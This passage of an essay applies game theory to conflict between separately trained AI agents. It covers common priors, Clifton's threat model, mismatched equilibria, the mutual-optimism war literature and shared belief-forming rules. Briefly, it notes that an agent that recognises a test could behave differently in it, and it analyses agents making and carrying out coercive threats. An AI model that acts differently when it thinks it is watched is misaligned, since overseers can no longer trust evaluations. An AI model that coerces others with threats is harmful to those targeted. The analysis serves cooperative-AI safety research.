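Row can guarantee at least 1 by playing Top, and Column can limit its loss to 1 by playing Left, so sensible players should choose those moves. But suppose their priors differ. Row is about to play Middle and thinks Column will play Centre with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. Row therefore expects to win 3 from Column, compared with 2 if it played Top. Column is about to play Centre and thinks Row will play Bottom with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3, so it expects to win 3 from Row. Each player is making the best choice given its beliefs.

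Aumann objects that such a model hides the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study. But it seems quite plausible as a picture of how real conflicts start. In 1904, Russia's and Japan's estimates of their own chances of winning a war also added up to well over 100%. Fearon traces that disagreement to private information, but different priors could produce the same overconfidence in agents that had no private information.

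Harsanyi was more cautious than Aumann about assuming a common prior. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he recommends one only where there is no special reason to do otherwise, and he extends his theory to games without one. There seems to be such a reason when rivals build their agents separately.

Theory is still useful without the assumption of common priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows the economist Stephen Morris in arguing against the view that "anything can happen" once priors differ. Morris also found a way to detect differing priors from behaviour. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) recounts his result that players with finitely many types have a common prior giving every type positive probability if and only if there is no acceptable bet between them. Roughly, a bet is acceptable if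 no type of either player expects to lose and at least one expects to gain. If one agent always puts an event at 70% and the other always puts it at 40%, the first will gladly pay the second 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and each expects to make 15 cents.

### The case against

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, used Aumann's theorem to argue against the assumption. The theorem implies that people with common priors could never disagree publicly about anything, but apparently rational people do so all the time. The assumption will therefore fail to explain important features of the world.

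Aumann had anticipated this argument in 1976. He granted that public disagreement might count against common priors, but thought the evidence inconclusive, because people who respect each other's judgement may still suspect each other of systematic biases. Lederman's four conditions weaken Morris's argument further. When two scientists have debated a theory for decades and still disagree, any of the conditions might have failed, so their priors might be the same. People may therefore have common priors and still fail to agree.

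Faruk Gul had a more basic objection, that it's unclear what the common prior assumption means. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted 2023) considers two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the players only ever have their present beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and the earlier stage with a shared prior is just a way of writing these down. That stage then has no meaning of its own, so neither does the claim that the players agreed during it. On the second, the earlier stage really happened. Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian, and finds it problematic to assume that the players agreed then or that they had beliefs about their own future actions.

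Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, try to make sense of the assumption without an earlier stage at which the agents held the same beliefs. They characterise two "local" versions of it that don't need one. With AI agents, the earlier stage may actually have existed. Two copies of one trained model start out identical and diverge only as they receive different inputs, so they come about as close as possible to having a literal common prior. Models from different developers start from different earlier stages.

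An argument from Hanson (2006) may also apply better to AI agents than to people. Suppose an agent accepts that it got its prior by accident and could just as well have had its counterpart's. If the accident had nothing to do with which events are likely, the agent has no reason to favour its own prior. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. AI agents could know a lot about those origins, down to the random numbers that set their starting weights. But a developer's choice of training data isn't an accident of this kind. Each developer probably thinks its own choices were better, and its agent may agree.

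### Can both agents have accurate beliefs about each other?

Clifton's April 2020 post presented the common prior as a practical problem for people who build AI agents. In the comments, Shah doubted that two agents could both have the beliefs the theory assumes. If agent A had complete, well-specified beliefs about agent B, those would have to cover B's beliefs about A. A would then need well-specified beliefs about itself, which Shah thought impossible. He concluded that at most one of the two agents could have such beliefs about the other.

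Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that the literature has a standard way around this. Both agents have beliefs about a single set of possible worlds, and each world specifies both agents' memories and the state of everything else. A's beliefs about B's beliefs then follow from A's beliefs about which world it is in. The agents need to share the list of worlds, or at least have lists they can combine consistently, but they can assign different probabilities to the worlds. Shah removed the passage from his planned summary.

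Dennis's proposal is essentially Harsanyi's lottery, except that the agents need not agree on the odds. It shows that two agents can have coherent beliefs about each other, but those beliefs can still conflict. Clifton replied that someone still has to choose the common prior, which is a selection problem. Many priors would work, and principals who choose separately may choose different ones.

Aumann's 1987 argument that players can't be unsure of each other's priors has a similar gap. He says that if A doesn't know B's prior, the description of the possible worlds is incomplete, and the modeller should split each world into several, one for each prior that B might have. A theorist can always do this on paper, but two AI agents would each have to do it themselves, and they might well split the worlds differently.

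A practical form of Shah's worry also remains. An agent with limited memory can't store a full model of a partner that is as complex as itself and is modelling it in return, so it has to use a simplified model. Its partner may simplify differently.

### Why separately built agents may start from different priors

Clifton doesn't expect agents from different principals to have the same priors by default, or even to know each other's priors. A neural network's prior is more likely to be a complicated property of its many weights than a number an engineer typed in. A network trained to negotiate may act as if a third of all threats were bluffs without storing that fraction anywhere, and its developers may not know that it does this. There may also be many reasonable priors for an agent with limited computing power, so two competent teams could easily end up with different ones.

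Training can also make agents' beliefs diverge. An agent that mostly met bluffers in training will tend to discount threats, while one that mostly met agents that followed through will tend to take them seriously. Strictly speaking, this is a difference in information, and ideal reasoners could pool what they had learned. But an agent can't easily share the experiences that shaped its weights, so in practice the difference will act like a difference in priors. Some pairs of agents will presumably have much more similar priors, for example if their developers used mostly the same data.

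Experience should then bring the agents' beliefs together, as it did with the coin. Aumann recalls that Leonard Savage, who laid much of the groundwork for Bayesian decision theory, liked to point out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. But high-stakes threats should be rare, so agents will have few chances to see how a counterpart behaves in one. Minor disputes may be a poor guide, since, as Leskelä pointed out, an agent that plans to cheat in one decisive encounter will behave honestly before it.

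### When more evidence doesn't help

Even unlimited evidence may not settle what another agent will do. A model of an agent is unidentifiable if some other model predicts the same observations, so that an observer can't tell the two apart with any amount of data. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* shows how this can cause bargaining to fail. The term "weak identifiability" also covers models that an observer could tell apart in principle, but not with a realistic amount of data.

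His example uses the ultimatum game. A Proposer has watched a Responder reject low offers many times and can think of two explanations. The Responder may hate unfair treatment, or it may be building a reputation because it expects later Proposers to offer more if it rejects low offers now.

Clifton describes the Responder with two numbers. F measures how much it dislikes accepting an unfair offer, which here means any offer below 40% of the pot. I measures how much it expects to gain in future by rejecting one. Accepting an unfair share s is worth s − F to the Responder, and rejecting it is worth I, so it accepts if s is greater than F + I. The Proposer considers two models:

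| | F (dislike of unfairness) | I (future gain from rejecting) | Lowest share accepted when there may be a future | Lowest share accepted when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness model** | 0.15 | 0.05 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.15 |
| **Reputation model** | 0.05 | 0.15 | just over 0.20 | just over 0.05 |

F and I add up to 0.20 in both models, so both predict that the Responder will accept offers above 20% and reject offers below that. Observing even a million games would therefore not change the probabilities the Proposer assigns to the two models.

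The Proposer now plays the Responder once, and both know that there will be no later games. Reputation no longer matters, so the two models predict different responses to low offers. The Responder accepts an offer just above 15% under both models, which leaves the Proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 5% leaves the Proposer with 0.95 if the reputation model is right and nothing if the fairness model is right. A Proposer that gives the two models equal probability expects about 0.475 from the low offer, so it makes the safe one. A Proposer that gives the reputation model a probability of 90% expects 0.855 from the low offer, slightly more than from the safe one, so it makes the low offer. If the fairness model is true, the Responder rejects that offer and neither gets anything.

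Clifton admits that he biased the example by choosing a prior with so much weight on the wrong model. With his numbers, the Proposer gambles only if it gives the reputation model a probability above about 89%. That threshold is lower when the models differ more. If F were 0.35 in the fairness model and 0.05 in the reputation model, with I making up the difference as before, the Proposer would gamble at any probability above 68%.

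A Target faces much the same puzzle with a Threatener that has punished every refusal so far, because the Threatener may punish by disposition or to protect its reputation. If it now makes a threat in secret, where its reputation isn't at stake, a Threatener that punishes by disposition will carry the threat out, while one that cares only about reputation will back down. Two Targets with different priors could then fall on opposite sides of the concession threshold, and neither could learn from the Threatener's record which of them is right.

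Clifton gives two reasons to expect this problem to be especially severe between strategic agents. Each agent has to model how the others model it, which adds more candidate models and so more ways to fit the same data. Agents also sometimes act to make their private information unidentifiable, like the pretenders who make the same threats as real Threateners. In principle, a better experiment could help, such as observing the agent when it is sure that nobody will learn of its choice. This would be easy to set up with AI agents, but the results would be hard to trust if the agent could recognise the test.

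Clifton suggests that developers could choose the agents' initial priors carefully, or make sure the agents can reason efficiently about the whole range of models that fit the evidence. The second remedy guards against an agent that settles on one convenient explanation, but it wouldn't have helped the Proposer above, which considered both models and still gambled.

### Matching beliefs and mismatched equilibria

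Agents can also clash when they agree on all the facts. Clifton's April 2020 post illustrates this with an asymmetric version of Chicken that the players repeat forever. His figures fit a game in which the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are −1.5 and 2 if player 1 swerves, and 5 and −1 if player 2 swerves.

One seemingly fair arrangement is to take turns swerving, which gives player 1 an average of 1.75 and player 2 an average of 0.5. Another is to equalise their payoffs at about 0.9 each, by having player 1 swerve 12 times for every 7 times that player 2 does. Either arrangement can be an equilibrium if each player threatens a long punishment for departing from it. More generally, the folk theorems show that there is an equilibrium for every attainable pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least what they could guarantee alone. Player 2 might even demand more than an equal share,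 arguing that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

Suppose player 1 takes turns while player 2 follows the equal-payoff plan. Player 1 swerves in 50% of rounds and player 2 in 7 rounds out of 19, or about 37%. Even if they never both swerve in the same round, they will crash in the remaining 13%. Each will see the other drive on when it should have swerved, and will start the punishment its own equilibrium prescribes.

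In this situation, called equilibrium mismatch, both players know the payoffs and neither has private information, so pooling what they know wouldn't help. Clifton worries that AI developers could cause it without noticing. Two teams might each train a population of agents until the agents treat each other fairly and no variant does better. Each team's agents would look safe when tested among themselves but could still do very badly against the other team's.

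Agents can have mismatched priors even when they agree on a rule. Suppose two agents agree to divide 100 units according to each side's chance of winning a fight, and each puts its own chance at 60%. Each then demands 60 units, for a total of 120. Baumann treats different notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs as separate obstacles to cooperation. Real agents could face both at once, and an observer who saw only the resulting conflict might struggle to tell which caused it.

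### Agents that are playing different games

In a footnote to the same post, Clifton mentions the more general problem that the agents may not even model their interaction as the same game. He points to work on "hypergames", which studies such conflicts and includes a 1980 article by P. G. Bennett.

Suppose Threatener thinks Target can only pay or refuse, but Target can also disable Threatener's systems before the deadline. If Threatener had given this even a 1% probability, it could have weighed the risk and raised its estimate as evidence came in. But it never considered the possibility, so it has no estimate to raise. The two agents might still agree on the probability of everything Threatener considered, and on which equilibrium to play in the game Threatener thinks they are in.

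Dennis's solution doesn't work here because the agents lack a shared list of possible worlds. An outside theorist who knew every move could write down a larger game and treat Threatener's oversight as one more difference in beliefs. Threatener can't do this until it thinks of the missing move, and Target may prefer not to mention that move.

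## How different priors lead to a threat being carried out

An agent that met mostly bluffers in training may later face an agent whose threats have always worked. Clifton's April 2020 post, *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models such an encounter between two agents, Threatener and Target. Even though each agent follows a sensible rule and nothing happens by chance, Threatener can end up punishing Target, which leaves both worse off.

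### Two probabilities and a threshold

In the model, Threatener either can or cannot bind itself to carry out a threat. It knows which, but Target doesn't. The outcome depends on two numbers:

- p_Ta is the probability Target assigns to Threatener being able to bind itself.
- p_Th is what Threatener thinks that probability is.

Threatener's p_Th is a guess about what Target believes, not an estimate of whether Threatener can bind itself, which Threatener already knows. Without better evidence, an agent will probably base this guess on its own prior, by asking how credible it would itself find such a threat.

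With the usual payoffs, Target loses 5 by giving in and expects to lose 10 × p_Ta by refusing, so it gives in if p_Ta is above 0.5. A Threatener that can bind itself gains 5 if Target gives in and loses 2 if it has to punish, so it makes the threat only if it expects Target to give in. It predicts this by doing Target's calculation with p_Th in place of p_Ta, so it makes the threat if p_Th is above 0.5.

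Threatener carries out the threat only if it makes one and Target refuses. This happens when p_Th is above the concession threshold and p_Ta is below it:

p_Th > (Target's loss from giving in) / (Target's loss from the harm) > p_Ta

For a Threatener that can bind itself, there are four cases:

| p_Th | p_Ta | Threatener | Target | Payoffs (Target, Threatener) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Threatens | Refuses | −10, −2 |
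| 0.3 | 0.7 | Stays silent | Would have given in | 0, 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Threatens | Gives in | −5, 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Stays silent | Would have refused | 0, 0 |

In the top row, Threatener expects to gain 5 but loses 2, because it has already committed itself when it learns that Target will refuse. If the two values are swapped, they are just as far apart, but Threatener now wrongly expects a refusal and makes no threat. It misses a gain of 5, and Target avoids a loss of 5.

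The outcome in the top row can occur even if Target isn't mistaken about anything. If exactly 30% of Threateners can bind themselves and all Threateners make the same threat, Target loses 3 on average by refusing and 5 by giving in, so it is right to refuse. The 30% then carry out their threats because they misjudged what Target believed.

Different priors do no harm in this model if Threatener knows about them. A Threatener that knew Target's figure was 0.3 would not make the threat, even if it thought that figure was foolish. Clifton's post therefore warns of incorrect beliefs about other agents' priors.

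In the comments, Shah preferred to say simply that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, rather than talk about priors and equilibria. He worried that the formal language would encourage solutions that depend on ideal agents and fail with real ones. Clifton replied that the formalism might reveal problems that are otherwise hard to see. The model partly supports Clifton, because it shows that Threatener needs to know only which side of the threshold Target is on to avoid disaster.

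### Where the gap lies

The size of the gap between p_Th and p_Ta doesn't determine the outcome of a single encounter. If p_Th is 0.51 and p_Ta is 0.49, Threatener carries out the threat. If they are 0.95 and 0.55, Target gives in, and if they are 0.45 and 0.05, Threatener stays silent.

Narrowing the gap between the agents' priors still helps on average. Agents will meet many combinations of demand and harm, each with its own threshold. If these thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold would fall between priors of 0.3 and 0.7 in 40% of encounters, but between priors of 0.45 and 0.55 in only 10%.

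Higher stakes can prevent a clash or cause one. If the harm rises from 10 to 50 and the demand stays at 5, the threshold falls to 0.1. With Threatener at 0.7 and Target at 0.3, both are now above it, so Target gives in where it would have refused before. But with Threatener at 0.2 and Target at 0.05, Threatener now makes a threat it wouldn't have made at the original stakes, Target refuses, and Target loses 50. If the demand and the harm both grow a hundredfold, the threshold doesn't change, so the same pairs clash and do a hundred times the damage.

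Very large harms also lower the threshold so far that small probabilities matter. With a harm of 5,000 and a demand of 5, the threshold is 0.1%. One agent might think the chance that Threatener can bind itself is 1%, and the other might think it is 0.01%. Nobody is good at telling such small probabilities apart, and for most purposes the agents agree that binding is nearly impossible, but their estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold.

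The problem is worse when Threatener can choose its demand, because it will ask for as much as it thinks Target will pay. If the harm is 10 and p_Th is 0.7, Threatener expects Target to pay anything below 7, so it might demand 6.9. A Target whose probability is 0.65 would pay only up to 6.5, so it refuses. If the demand had been fixed at 5, both probabilities would have been well above the threshold of 0.5, and Target would have paid. Demanding 6.9 raises the threshold to 0.69, just below Threatener's own estimate, so even a slight overestimate leads to a carried-out threat. Threatener would leave a margin only if it doubted its estimate.

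### How far a common prior protects

According to Clifton's post, agents that agree on the probability never carry out threats against each other. A threat is carried out only if p_Th and p_Ta are on opposite sides of the threshold, which is impossible if they are equal. But this result relies on conditions that often won't hold.

Even when the agents share a prior, a threat may be carried out if Target has private information, because their probabilities may differ by the time Target decides. Suppose both start with a 60% probability that Threatener can bind itself, but Target may have found signs in Threatener's code that Threatener can't. Target finds such signs 30% of the time if Threatener can bind itself and 60% of the time if it can't. If Target finds them, it lowers its probability to 43% and refuses. If it finds none, it raises its probability to 72% and gives in. A Threatener that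 can bind itself therefore expects to succeed 70% of the time and to gain 2.9 on average, so it makes the threat and has to carry it out 30% of the time.

Threatener also has to know the threshold. Both agents may put the probability at 0.6 while Threatener thinks the threshold is 0.5. If Target would actually lose 7 by giving in, perhaps because others would hear about it and make their own demands, the threshold is 0.7 and Target refuses. Threatener didn't know the threshold in the gamble on resolve described earlier either, but there it knew it was gambling.

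The model also assumes that Target uses the same probability after it hears the threat as before. That makes sense only if Threateners that can't bind themselves make the same threat as often as those that can. If only Threateners that can bind themselves made threats, any threat would prove that it was real. Even a Target that started at 0.3 would then give in, and the mismatch wouldn't matter.

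Pretenders, the Threateners who can't inflict the harm, will all make the threat if bluffing carries no penalty and they expect it to work, but they may stay silent if a failed bluff would leave them worse off. In the earlier bluffing example, both agents knew that only 20% of Threateners could inflict the harm. Under the rule in Clifton's model, a Threatener should then stay silent, because 20% is far below the threshold of 0.5. But in the example's equilibrium, enough pretenders stayed silent that threats sometimes worked, and Threateners carried out some of the threats that failed. The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which every Threatener stays silent, so the common prior doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play.

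The guarantee therefore covers only cases where Target has no information of its own, Threatener knows the threshold, and bluffers and committed agents make threats equally often.

The threat can make Target more confident that it's facing a bluff, rather than alert it to the mismatch. A Target at 0.3 knows that it will refuse, and may assume that Threatener knows this too. If so, it will infer that a Threatener able to bind itself would have stayed silent, and that only a bluffer, which loses nothing if Target refuses, would have made the threat. As long as Target is wrong about what Threatener knows, more careful reasoning makes it more certain to refuse.

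### Known and hidden risks

So far, Threatener has treated p_Th as a fact. A more careful Threatener would admit that it isn't sure what Target believes. Suppose it thinks p_Ta is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. By its estimate, there is then a 60% chance that p_Ta is above the threshold of 0.5. These are the same odds as in the gamble on resolve, so the threat is again worth 2.2 on average, and Threatener makes it.

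If those odds are right, Threatener has knowingly taken a risk, and better information about Target's beliefs would be valuable to it. A Threatener that is certain p_Ta is 0.7 expects to gain 5, sees no risk, and thinks it has nothing to find out.

Learning of the risk wouldn't always stop Threatener. If it would lose only 2 by punishing a refusal, it may go ahead even when it expects Target to refuse more often than not. If it would lose 50, a 10% chance of refusal is enough to deter it, because making the threat would lose it 0.5 on average. So certainty about Target's beliefs is most dangerous when carrying out the threat would be ruinous for Threatener as well, because a Threatener with even modest doubts wouldn't make such a threat.

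Threatener can also misjudge the odds even when it knows that Target might not give in. If it thinks 60% of Targets will give in when only 20% will, it expects to gain an average of 2.2 per threat but loses an average of 0.6.

An outsider who saw only one threat carried out couldn't tell whether Threatener had knowingly risked a refusal or had misjudged the odds of one. Over many threats, a Threatener that had judged the odds correctly would be refused about as often as it expected. But few agents will make enough high-stakes threats for anyone to check this.

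### The dispute over mutual optimism

Scholars of war have debated a similar question. Geoffrey Blainey proposed the mutual optimism explanation, that wars usually start when two states have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power, so no settlement satisfies both. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that this doesn't explain war between rational states with a common prior.

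A dice game illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or loses anything. A player who thought only about her own die would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should decline with it. Bob reasons the same way, so both now play only with a 5 or 6. Then a 5 can at best tie, so they decline with that too. If both played only with a 6, they would always tie and still pay the fee, so they never play, even with a 6.

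States that are about to fight should reason similarly. Each should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that it's strong, and become less confident. Fey and Ramsay prove that there's no equilibrium with war if the states share a prior, process information rationally and can both see when war is about to happen. They also assume that war requires both states to stand firm, and that either can instead choose a settlement whose terms don't depend on how the states reached it.

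For the proof, suppose that war occurs in some set of situations, and that both states know when they are in this set. Each state must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, on average across the set, or it would have settled. When the two states' expectations are added together, their chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares under the settlement. The combined costs of war would then have to be zero or less, which contradicts the assumption that war is costly.

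This step fails without a common prior. The two states' chances of winning sum to 1 only if both states average over the situations with the same probabilities. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war reduces each state's payoff by 10. If one state's prior gives it a 70% chance of winning and the other state's prior gives that state a 60% chance, they expect 60 and 50 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. Seeing that the other is willing to fight needn't change either state's mind, because each can attribute the other's confidence to a bad prior.

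Fey and Ramsay accept that different priors can lead to war in their setting. They also prove that any model with different priors is equivalent to one in which the states share a prior but make mistakes in processing information. Some of these mistakes, such as ignoring bad news or failing to draw conclusions from silence, don't lead to war, so some differences in priors must be harmless too. Fey and Ramsay prefer to model mistakes because a model that assumes different priors doesn't explain where they came from. This objection is weaker for AI agents, since separate training is an obvious source of different priors.

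*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) defends Blainey's explanation without giving up the common prior. In its main model, one state makes a final offer to another that may be strong or weak. Suppose the second state wins a war 75% of the time if it's strong and 25% if it's weak, and that each state loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A strong state then accepts 0.65 of the prize or more, and a weak one accepts 0.15 or more. The first state can guarantee peace by offering 0.65, but it does better on average by offering 0.15 if it thinks the chance that the second state is strong is below 5/7. That offer leads to war if the second state is strong.

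In this model, war happens if and only if both states are optimistic, meaning that the first thinks its opponent is probably weak enough to make a low offer worth the risk, and the second knows that it is strong. The first state takes this risk knowingly, much as in Fearon's account. Fey and Ramsay had already objected to models of this sort because, once the opponent rejects the low offer, the first state knows the opponent is strong and would like to offer more, but the rules don't allow it to. They argue that if the two states had a "hot line", one of them would always call and make a proposal that prevented the war.

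Slantchev and Tarar argue that a rejection may leave the first state optimistic if there are more than two types of opponent. For example, if the opponent's chance of winning is equally likely to be 25%, 50% or 75%, the first state starts with the lowest offer. After a rejection, it would still rather try the middle offer than make the highest one, which would guarantee peace.

They also show that if the first state can answer every rejection with a new offer, and war can't start while it keeps talking, it will never concede anything. The dissatisfied state is then stuck with terms it finds worse than war. They find the same flaw in Fey and Ramsay's own model. In one example, a state expects 1/4 from war but only 1/5 from the settlement. It would rather fight, but the other state can impose the settlement just by choosing to negotiate.

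This criticism seems right for coercion. Threatener would not make a threat that Target could cancel by asking to talk. Target can prevent the harm only by meeting the demand, and a Threatener that has truly committed itself can't agree to negotiate.

Slantchev and Tarar also explain why the reasoning in the dice game fails when bluffing is possible. They use the example of two people who trade by shaking hands. Someone who holds out a hand reveals that she expects to gain from the trade, because the other person might accept. In a crisis, a weak state may likewise signal that it is ready to fight, hoping that the other will back away and offer better terms. The signal is then weak evidence of strength unless it carries a real risk of war. A threat that the sender loses nothing by making has the same defect, which is why Target in Clifton's model can learn nothing from one.

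Both sides in this exchange assumed a common prior in their main results. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, Smith and Stam (2004) instead modelled two nations that bargain while they fight and have different priors about which would eventually win. In their model, a dispute is less likely to lead to renewed fighting after a long war than after a short one, presumably because a long war gives the two sides more evidence and brings their beliefs closer together. Fey and Ramsay (2005) replied in *The Common Priors Assumption* that such models are mathematically consistent, but that Smith and Stam had overstated the limits of the usual approach. In their answer, *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) still treated divergent beliefs as one of the fundamental potential causes of war in their model.

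Even if fighting does bring beliefs together, that helps little with threats. Two armies can fight for a month, revise their estimates and settle. When a Threatener destroys what Target values in a single act, Target learns that it wasn't bluffing, but by then there may be nothing left to bargain over.

### Disagreements that both sides know about

In the war example, the two states can know each other's priors exactly and still fight, but in Clifton's model, a Threatener that knows Target's prior never carries out a threat. The outcomes differ because a state deciding whether to fight relies on its own estimate of who will win, whereas a Threatener deciding whether to make a threat already knows whether the threat is real and cares only about what Target believes.

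Lawsuits resemble the war example. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) reviews a standard model in which a plaintiff and a defendant can settle or go to court. They fail to settle if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than their combined legal costs, as a share of the award. Suppose the award is 100 and each side's legal costs are 10. The plaintiff thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 60 from a trial after costs and won't accept less. The defendant puts that chance at 40%, so it expects to lose 50 including costs and won't pay more. They go to court even if each knows what the other thinks.

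*Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows that players can agree without trouble even when they are optimistic about how well they will do in later bargaining. In its model, two players divide a dollar that shrinks with each round of delay. In each round, one of them is picked at random to make an offer, which is an advantage. Each player thinks he is more likely to be picked than the other player believes.

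Suppose two players have two rounds to agree on how to split a dollar, which is worth only 60 cents in the second round and nothing after that. Whoever makes the second-round offer can take all 60 cents, because the other player would get nothing by refusing. If each player is certain that he will make that offer, each insists on at least 60 cents in the first round. They can't agree in that round because their demands add up to more than a dollar.

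With four rounds, they agree at once. Suppose that the dollar keeps 60% of its value from each round to the next, and each player is always certain that he will make all the remaining offers. Working backwards:

- In round 4, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
- In round 3, each expects to get everything a round later, so each wants 60% of what is left, and they fail to agree.
- In round 2, both know that round 3 will be wasted. Waiting until round 4 is worth only 36% of what is left, so a player accepts 36% and the one making the offer keeps 64%.
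- In round 1, each expects to get that 64%, which is worth about 38% after a round's delay. Two claims of 38% fit comfortably within one dollar, so they agree.

Optimism about the distant future destroys value that the players would otherwise have fought over, so they have less to be optimistic about in the near future. Yildiz proves more generally that players agree immediately if both know they will remain optimistic for long enough.

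Yildiz notes that optimism can still matter. The result requires that each player knows the other's beliefs and that neither expects to change their mind much. It concerns their shares of a future agreement, not what they could get by walking away. In later work on players who expect to learn, Yildiz found that an optimist may wait because they think events will prove them right and persuade the other side. According to his 2010 review, players who wait for this reason can lose about 17% of what they are dividing, and players who wait for a deadline can lose about half.

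These conditions limit where the result applies to agents that threaten each other. It may well apply to two AI agents haggling over a long-term contract when each knows that the other is overconfident. It doesn't apply when Threatener is wrong about what Target believes, or when the two disagree about what would happen if bargaining failed. Compellent threats also generally need a deadline, which removes the long future that leads Yildiz's optimists to agree without delay.

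### What a historical misjudgement can show

Clifton's post suggests that many cases of misperception in international relations could be modelled as incorrect beliefs about others' priors. This is hard to confirm in any particular case, because leaders rarely write down their probabilities, let alone their priors. Russia was clearly overconfident before its 1904 war with Japan, but Fearon traced this to Japan's better intelligence, so the two sides could have started from the same prior.

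The Taliban's position in September 2001 is closer to Clifton's model, because it involved an explicit threat. President George W. Bush demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda or share their fate. They refused, American bombing began on 7 October, and by December they had lost power. The Taliban may look like a Target that put p_Ta too low.

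Another possible explanation is that the Taliban fully believed the threat but saw little reason to comply. Spaniel and Bils (2018), in *Slow to Learn*, point out that the United States had made clear that it wanted Osama bin Laden, but not whether it also wanted to change the regime. If it did, the Taliban might have lost power even after handing him over.

To add this doubt to the running game, let u be the probability Target assigns to a Threatener that can inflict the harm doing so even after Target gives in. Target then expects to lose 5 plus 10 × p × u if it gives in, and still 10 × p if it refuses. It gives in only if p × (1 − u) is above 0.5. If u is 0.3, the threshold for p rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If u is 0.5 or more, Target refuses even if it is certain that the threat is real.

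If Threatener sees only the refusal, it can't tell these cases apart, though they require opposite responses. If Target thinks the threat is a bluff, Threatener could prevent the harm by proving that it has bound itself to carry out the threat. If Target expects to suffer the harm anyway, such proof won't help, and may convince Target that Threatener was always going to attack. Target instead needs a guarantee that Threatener will leave it alone if it complies.

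## Agreeing in advance on how to form beliefs

Clifton's main remedy for mismatched priors is for the principals to agree, before they deploy their agents, on how those agents will judge whether a threat is real. This may seem odd, because a person can't simply decide to believe that a coin is biased, and an agent that adopted a probability to please a rival would be ignoring its evidence.

A developer already picks one of many reasonable priors, knowingly or not, when it chooses the training data and network design. Two developers could pick the same prior without either rejecting any evidence. Alternatively, each agent could keep its own opinion but act on an agreed figure in one kind of encounter. Companies with different inflation forecasts do something similar when they sign a contract tied to an official price index.

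### How much the principals would have to share

The principals could build a single agent together, which would have no counterpart to misjudge, and nobody would have to enforce anything. Clifton doesn't know how likely this is, and rivals who could agree on one agent's goals would already have settled most of what they might fight about. A commenter on his April 2020 post added that multiple agents avoid a single point of failure and keep any one principal from gathering too much power.

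The principals could instead build separate agents but choose both learning algorithms together. In Clifton's model, a learning algorithm specifies how an agent turns everything it has observed into actions, including how it forms probabilities, so the principals could make sure that both agents always form the same probability from the same public evidence. They could also have each agent punish departures from an agreed standard of fairness. But they would have to open their training to a rival, and Clifton accepts that full coordination may be unrealistic.

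The least demanding option is for principals to agree only on a rule that their agents will use in the highest-stakes encounters. Each principal otherwise trains its agent however it likes.

### A shared rule and its inputs

Clifton suggests that the common probability should be the one that best fits what both agents have seen:

p_shared = the value of p that minimises L(p, H)

H is the data that both sides have observed, and L is a loss function, an agreed measure of how badly a probability fits the data. Threatener then threatens only if p_shared is above the concession threshold, and Target gives in only if p_shared is above that same threshold. Unlike in the model with two priors, they can't end up on opposite sides of it.

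Suppose both agents know of 20 past threats that a Target refused, 12 of which the Threatener carried out. If L is the sum of squared errors, it equals 12(1 − p)² + 8p², which is smallest at p = 0.6. This is above the running game's threshold of 0.5, so Threatener makes the threat and Target yields.

Now suppose the principals had agreed to count only the 8 cases most similar to the present one, and that Threateners carried out their threats in 2 of those. The rule then gives a probability of 0.25 that Threatener would carry out a threat. Target would refuse, so Threatener would gain nothing by making a threat and stays silent.

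Threatener doesn't have to punish anyone whichever data the agents use, but the choice changes each agent's payoff by 5. A principal that expects its agent to make threats will argue for using all 20 cases, and one that expects its agent to receive them will argue for using the 8. The principals therefore have to bargain over the data too, and they can deadlock over that as well.

The principals also have reason to dispute the choice of loss function, because it affects the estimate. If L adds up the plain errors instead of their squares, it equals 12 − 4p for the 20 cases, and the best fit is p = 1. With very little data, the principals will probably want to make the estimate less extreme. A single carried-out threat gives p = 1 under squared errors, but 2/3 if they add two imaginary threats, one carried out and one not. Those imaginary cases amount to a prior, and since high-stakes threats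 are rare, that prior could easily determine the estimate.

More data won't always help. Clifton's two models of the Responder in the ultimatum game fit every past game equally well, so the rule needs a tie-breaker to choose between them. The record may also be biased, because we only learn whether a Threatener was bluffing when the Target refuses, and Targets are more likely to refuse threats that look like bluffs.

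Threateners can also use a published rule to work out exactly how many punishments will make their threats credible. If they have carried out 2 of 8 similar threats, carrying out the next 5 raises the figure to 7 in 13, just above the threshold. In the running game, a Threatener loses 10 by doing this and its victims lose 50. The Threatener recovers its loss with two successful threats. The principals could limit this by excluding the Threatener's own record, but that record is the most relevant evidence of what it will do.

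Finally, the agents have to obey the rule even when they privately disagree with it. A Target that has found signs of bluffing in Threatener's code may put the probability that the threat is real at 43% when the rule gives 60%. It then expects to lose 4.3 by refusing and 5 by paying, so it wants to refuse. If it refuses and Threatener was relying on the rule, Threatener may have to carry out the threat.

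### Why the agents can't just report what they believe

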